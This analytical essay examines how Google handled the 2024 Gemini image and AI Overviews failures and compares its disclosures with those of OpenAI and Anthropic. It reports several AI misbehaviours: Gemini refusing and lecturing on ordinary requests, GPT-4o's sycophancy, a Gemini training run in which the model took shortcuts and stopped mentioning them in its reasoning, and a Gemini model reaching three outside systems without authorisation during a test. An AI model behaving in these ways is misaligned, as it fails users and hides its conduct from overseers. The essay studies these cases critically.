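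An example in the later version suggests that Google had not yet recognised the problem. The example shows two replies to a user who wanted a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard wrote the page. Gemini called the project "ethically questionable", recommended NASA's website and told the user to think critically. Google labelled Gemini's reply "safer and more helpful". Declining to write the page is defensible, but Gemini used the same lecturing tone in February when it refused to draw white people. If Google's evaluators scored such replies as helpful, their tests were unlikely to detect the fault.

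The bias tests had a similar gap. One, the Bias Benchmark for QA, gives scores from −1 for answers that counter stereotypes to 1 for answers that reinforce them. A model that overcorrected on those questions would have scored below zero, but Gemini averaged close to zero. But the benchmark's questions are based on known harmful stereotypes, and a request to list the achievements of white people doesn't involve one. Google acknowledged that its models had nearly reached maximum accuracy on most of these tests and that it needed new tests.

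Google also described the difficulty with patches more openly here than in either of its public explanations. It wrote that it is often hard to fix a newly discovered kind of harmful query quickly and to make the fix work for other queries. Its solution was to train models to reason about the policy behind an example instead of learning only the example. The passage is about harmful requests, but the same difficulty arose in 2026, when overviews disappeared for "liver function tests" and not for "lft reference range".

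### How pictures of people came back

Raghavan promised that Google would do "extensive testing" before restoring the feature. He also wrote that he could not rule out more embarrassing results, but said Google would act whenever it identified an issue.

Google announced the return on 28 August 2024, in a post that SiliconANGLE (2024) attributed to Dave Citron, a senior director of product management for Gemini. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying customers would get an early version first, starting in English. Google had released the original feature in most countries at once in February, so this time a smaller group would find any remaining faults. Google did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, and none of these limits concerned race or history.

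Google claimed "significant progress" on pictures of people and credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It described one principle, that users stay in control of the creative process and can ask for changes if they don't like a picture. This may reflect a real change of priorities, since in February the tool had often favored the variety Google wanted over what users asked for. But Google gave no test results in the post and did not mention the pause, what had been wrong with the earlier pictures of people, or what had caused the faults.

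### What Google measured in Imagen 2

Google gave more detail in *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024), the technical report on the new image model. The team generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and sorted the people in them by apparent skin tone, gender and age. They measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which has ten steps from lightest to darkest. The report also gives results for Imagen 2.

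| People in pictures of professions | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tones 1–3 (lightest) | 71% | 59% |
| Skin tones 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
| Skin tones 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Skin tones 9–10 (darkest) | 0% | 0.3% |
| Perceived as female | 30% | 36% |
| Under 35, among those perceived as female | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, among those perceived as male | 64% | 60% |

These figures show that Imagen 2 on its own drew mostly light-skinned people and mostly men. The variety in the February pictures therefore almost certainly came from something the app added, a point Google's executives had left open. The figures support Raghavan's distinction between the app and the underlying models better than anything he offered. They also show that the tuning was meant to offset a real skew in the image model's weights. However, the test covered professions, not popes or Vikings, and Google may have measured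 a different build of Imagen 2 from the one in the app. The team did not connect the figures with the pause.

Imagen 3 also produced more varied pictures than Imagen 2 when the team used generic requests for people. The share of requests that produced pictures of only one perceived gender fell from half to about 15%. Google had therefore changed the image model itself, which fits Pichai's remark in May about retraining. A less skewed image model needs less correction from the app, so this change could have made the old fault less likely. Some skew remained, and the outside tests of Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 Fast described earlier also found it.

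The team also described checks that closely match the February failures. Evaluators looked for pictures that did not fit a demographic term in the request, including terms implied by a historically or culturally defined group. This covers both the white couple and the German soldier of 1943. Red-teamers tried to provoke "historical inaccuracies". Google's two pages on Imagen 2 mention no such checks, and Google very probably added them because of the February failures, but the team said only that its risk assessment drew on "real-world incidents" among other sources. Two months after the pause, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) had likewise described monitoring such incidents as one way Google DeepMind finds risks.

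Google reported the result of the demographic check in one sentence, saying that the model "matched user expected behavior". It gave no error rate or number of requests. Google published detailed percentages for skin tone but none for historical accuracy, the problem that had led to the pause.

The check also tested only the image model, while the fault was most likely in the app. Imagen 2 might have passed it in January 2024, since ImageFX used the same model and drew medieval English people accurately. The team acknowledged that products using Imagen 3 might perform differently and wrote that Google evaluates them separately, but it did not give those results. It also explained that a model that refused every request would break no policy but would still fail its users, so Google had developed Imagen 3 to follow requests as closely as possible, but it gave no refusal rate.

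Newer Gemini models generate images themselves instead of passing requests to a separate Imagen model, according to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*. If one of them drew an eighteenth-century senator with the wrong sex, Google would find it harder to blame the app rather than the model. Some of these models can also reason about a request before drawing and use Google Search to verify facts, which resembles the remedy that Wan and colleagues tested. Google's examples are weather maps, stock charts and recent events, so they don't show how well this works for historical images. The one outside test of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier covered only occupations.

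### A stronger claim about hallucination

The original Gemini report also has figures relevant to AI Overviews. Google had trained Gemini Pro to stick to a text it was given, to avoid inventing facts when it had no text, and to hedge on unanswerable questions, including those with false premises.

| Test of Gemini Pro | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers to factual questions | 7.9% | 3.4% |
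| Score for attributing answers to the text supplied | 40.2% | 59.7% |
| Correct hedging on unanswerable questions | 0% | 69.3% |

Even after training aimed at the problem, Gemini Pro failed to hedge on about three in ten of these questions, and its attribution score was about 60%. Google had built the test sets to be difficult, and the model that writes overviews is a different, customised version. Still, Google had published evidence of both weaknesses five months before it launched AI Overviews, which went on to make similar errors. It answered "How many rocks should I eat?", a question with a false premise, and its answer about Obama did not follow from the text supplied.

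The failures of May 2024 were therefore consistent with the figures Google had reported for Gemini, and none of those figures needed revising. Google's public claims about the search feature, however, had become more confident. Venkatachary warned in October 2023 that the feature might hallucinate, but Reid said in May 2024 that it generally doesn't, just after a run of evidence to the contrary.

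Reid was using the word more narrowly, and Google might also have had new test results. But she did not mention the earlier guide, so readers could not tell whether the feature itself had improved.

### How a patch can leave the argument broken

In a safety case, Google would have to make such a change explicit. A pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, has a similar structure. Its numbered claims include that the models are weak at deception on complex tasks and that they lack consistent dangerous goals. Under each, Anthropic asks whether deception could have distorted the evidence. A reader who doubts one piece of evidence can see which claim depends on it.

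Eliminative argumentation, a method developed by John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein at Carnegie Mellon University, classifies reasons to doubt an argument, called defeaters, by whether they count against a claim, the evidence for it or the inference between them. Suppose Google argued in 2024 that its image tool would depict people acceptably because red teams had tested it extensively and found no serious problem. A picture of a female pope counts against the claim. Discovering that testers had never asked for historical figures would count against the inference, because their tests could not then show how the tool depicts popes.

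Blocking the word "pope" would remove one counterexample but leave the inference as weak as before, whereas adding historical requests to the tests would fix it. By this standard, the new checks on Imagen 3 were more than cosmetic, although Google didn't revise any claim. Outsiders can't judge how well the checks fixed the problem without seeing the results.

The argument for AI Overviews assumes that top web results support what an overview says and that those results are usually sound. The glue recipe undermines the assumption that the results are sound, a problem Google partly fixed by limiting forum posts. The Obama answer undermines the assumption that the results support the overview, and Reid was too vague about misread pages for readers to judge whether Google had fixed that problem. The liver test ranges are worse for the argument, because an overview could meet both conditions and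 still mislead patients by leaving information out.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed linking the claims in a safety case to indicators that the developer monitors while the system is in use. A bad reading would prompt a review of the claims that depend on that indicator. One indicator for AI Overviews might be the share of factual claims that a cited page contradicts, which Xu and colleagues put at 2.7% in spring 2026. If Google had set a limit of, say, 1%, it would have had to reconsider what it says about web results backing up the answers. Google can measure this much better than outsiders can because it has the model, the retrieved pages and the real queries.

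### Three later disclosures

OpenAI came closer to meeting the test in 2025. That April it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had done well in automated tests and user trials, and that OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It called the release a mistake and undertook to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. OpenAI named the evidence it had relied on and explained why that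 evidence was not enough, which Google never did for its "extensive adversarial testing".

Anthropic was similarly direct in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, writing that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It then added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, and said that finding the most worrying behaviours before release is still difficult.

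*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's own example, from October 2026. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning. According to figures from the accompanying safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, so the penalty probably taught the model not to mention them.

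Google identified the mistake in training, measured its effect and compared the affected run with one that lacked the mistake. This kind of evidence was missing in 2024. A comparison between the Gemini app and Imagen 2 would have provided it for the pictures of popes.

Even so, the Argon disclosure does not revise a claim. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the disclosure did not affect any statement about a released model. It also supported a rule that Google already followed. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes Google's statement that it avoids using the results of its monitoring as a training signal. It is easier for a company to publish bad figures when they come from a model the public never used and support its existing policy.

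| Statement | Earlier claim named? | Evidence against it? | New claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan, February 2024 | No | Yes, two faults | No, only a general warning about mistakes |
| Reid, May 2024 | No | Yes, several errors | Yes, but a more confident one |
| Return of pictures, August 2024 | No | No | Yes, users stay in control |
| Imagen 3 report, August 2024 | No | No | Yes, the model matches what users expect |
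| OpenAI on GPT-4o, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic on its auditing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google on the Argon training run, 2026 | None at stake | Does not apply | No, an existing rule confirmed |

By 2026 Google was publishing far more about its models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, by Mowshowitz's count, and has a section on the key assumptions behind Google's assessment of whether people could lose control of the model. The report is close in form to a safety case, but for catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google explains less about the everyday behaviour that went wrong in 2024. The separate 14-page model card gives scores for safety, tone and refusals, so Google now publishes a measure related to over-refusal. Mowshowitz summed up those scores as "number is better". He complained that he often could not tell what results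 in the longer report meant, and that Google compared Argon with whichever older model made Argon look better.

### Whether a product fault needs a revised claim

Google could reply that it had no need to revise its claims. Claims about alignment concern whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, and the image tool largely did what it was tuned to do. On this view, the instructions were bad, and Google could fix them without revising what it had said about alignment. It could add that issuing a formal revision for every bug would make the important ones harder to notice.

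Google made a similar distinction in September 2026, when it disclosed that a Gemini model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems during a security test in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) noted that Google had been one of the few AI companies not to have disclosed such an incident. According to RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*, Google did not regard the incident as misalignment, because the model had mistaken the systems for part of the exercise and stopped once it had access. Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety organisation Nightingale Collective, objected that Google had disclosed the incident too late and ruled out a more serious explanation too quickly.

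The reply is convincing for some of the 2024 faults. Google's rule for when to show an overview failed on the rocks query, and Google could improve that rule without revising any claim about Gemini. The same is true of the historical pictures if an instruction in one app caused the fault, which the figures for Imagen 2 make likely.

The case for treating the refusals and the misread pages as product faults is much weaker. Both probably came from how a language model behaved, and Google builds several products on the same base models. Google would have to show that the faults did not also occur when those models were used elsewhere, and it published no evidence of that. A business choosing a Gemini model to summarise medical leaflets would want to know that a related model had reversed the meaning of a book chapter.

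The reply also holds only if claims about alignment are the only ones worth revising. Google had made more modest claims about its testing and about how well its models follow their sources, and it could have corrected those in a sentence or two. Brin had already told developers that the testing of image generation was not thorough. For AI Overviews, Google could have repeated the warning about misread pages from its 2023 guide.
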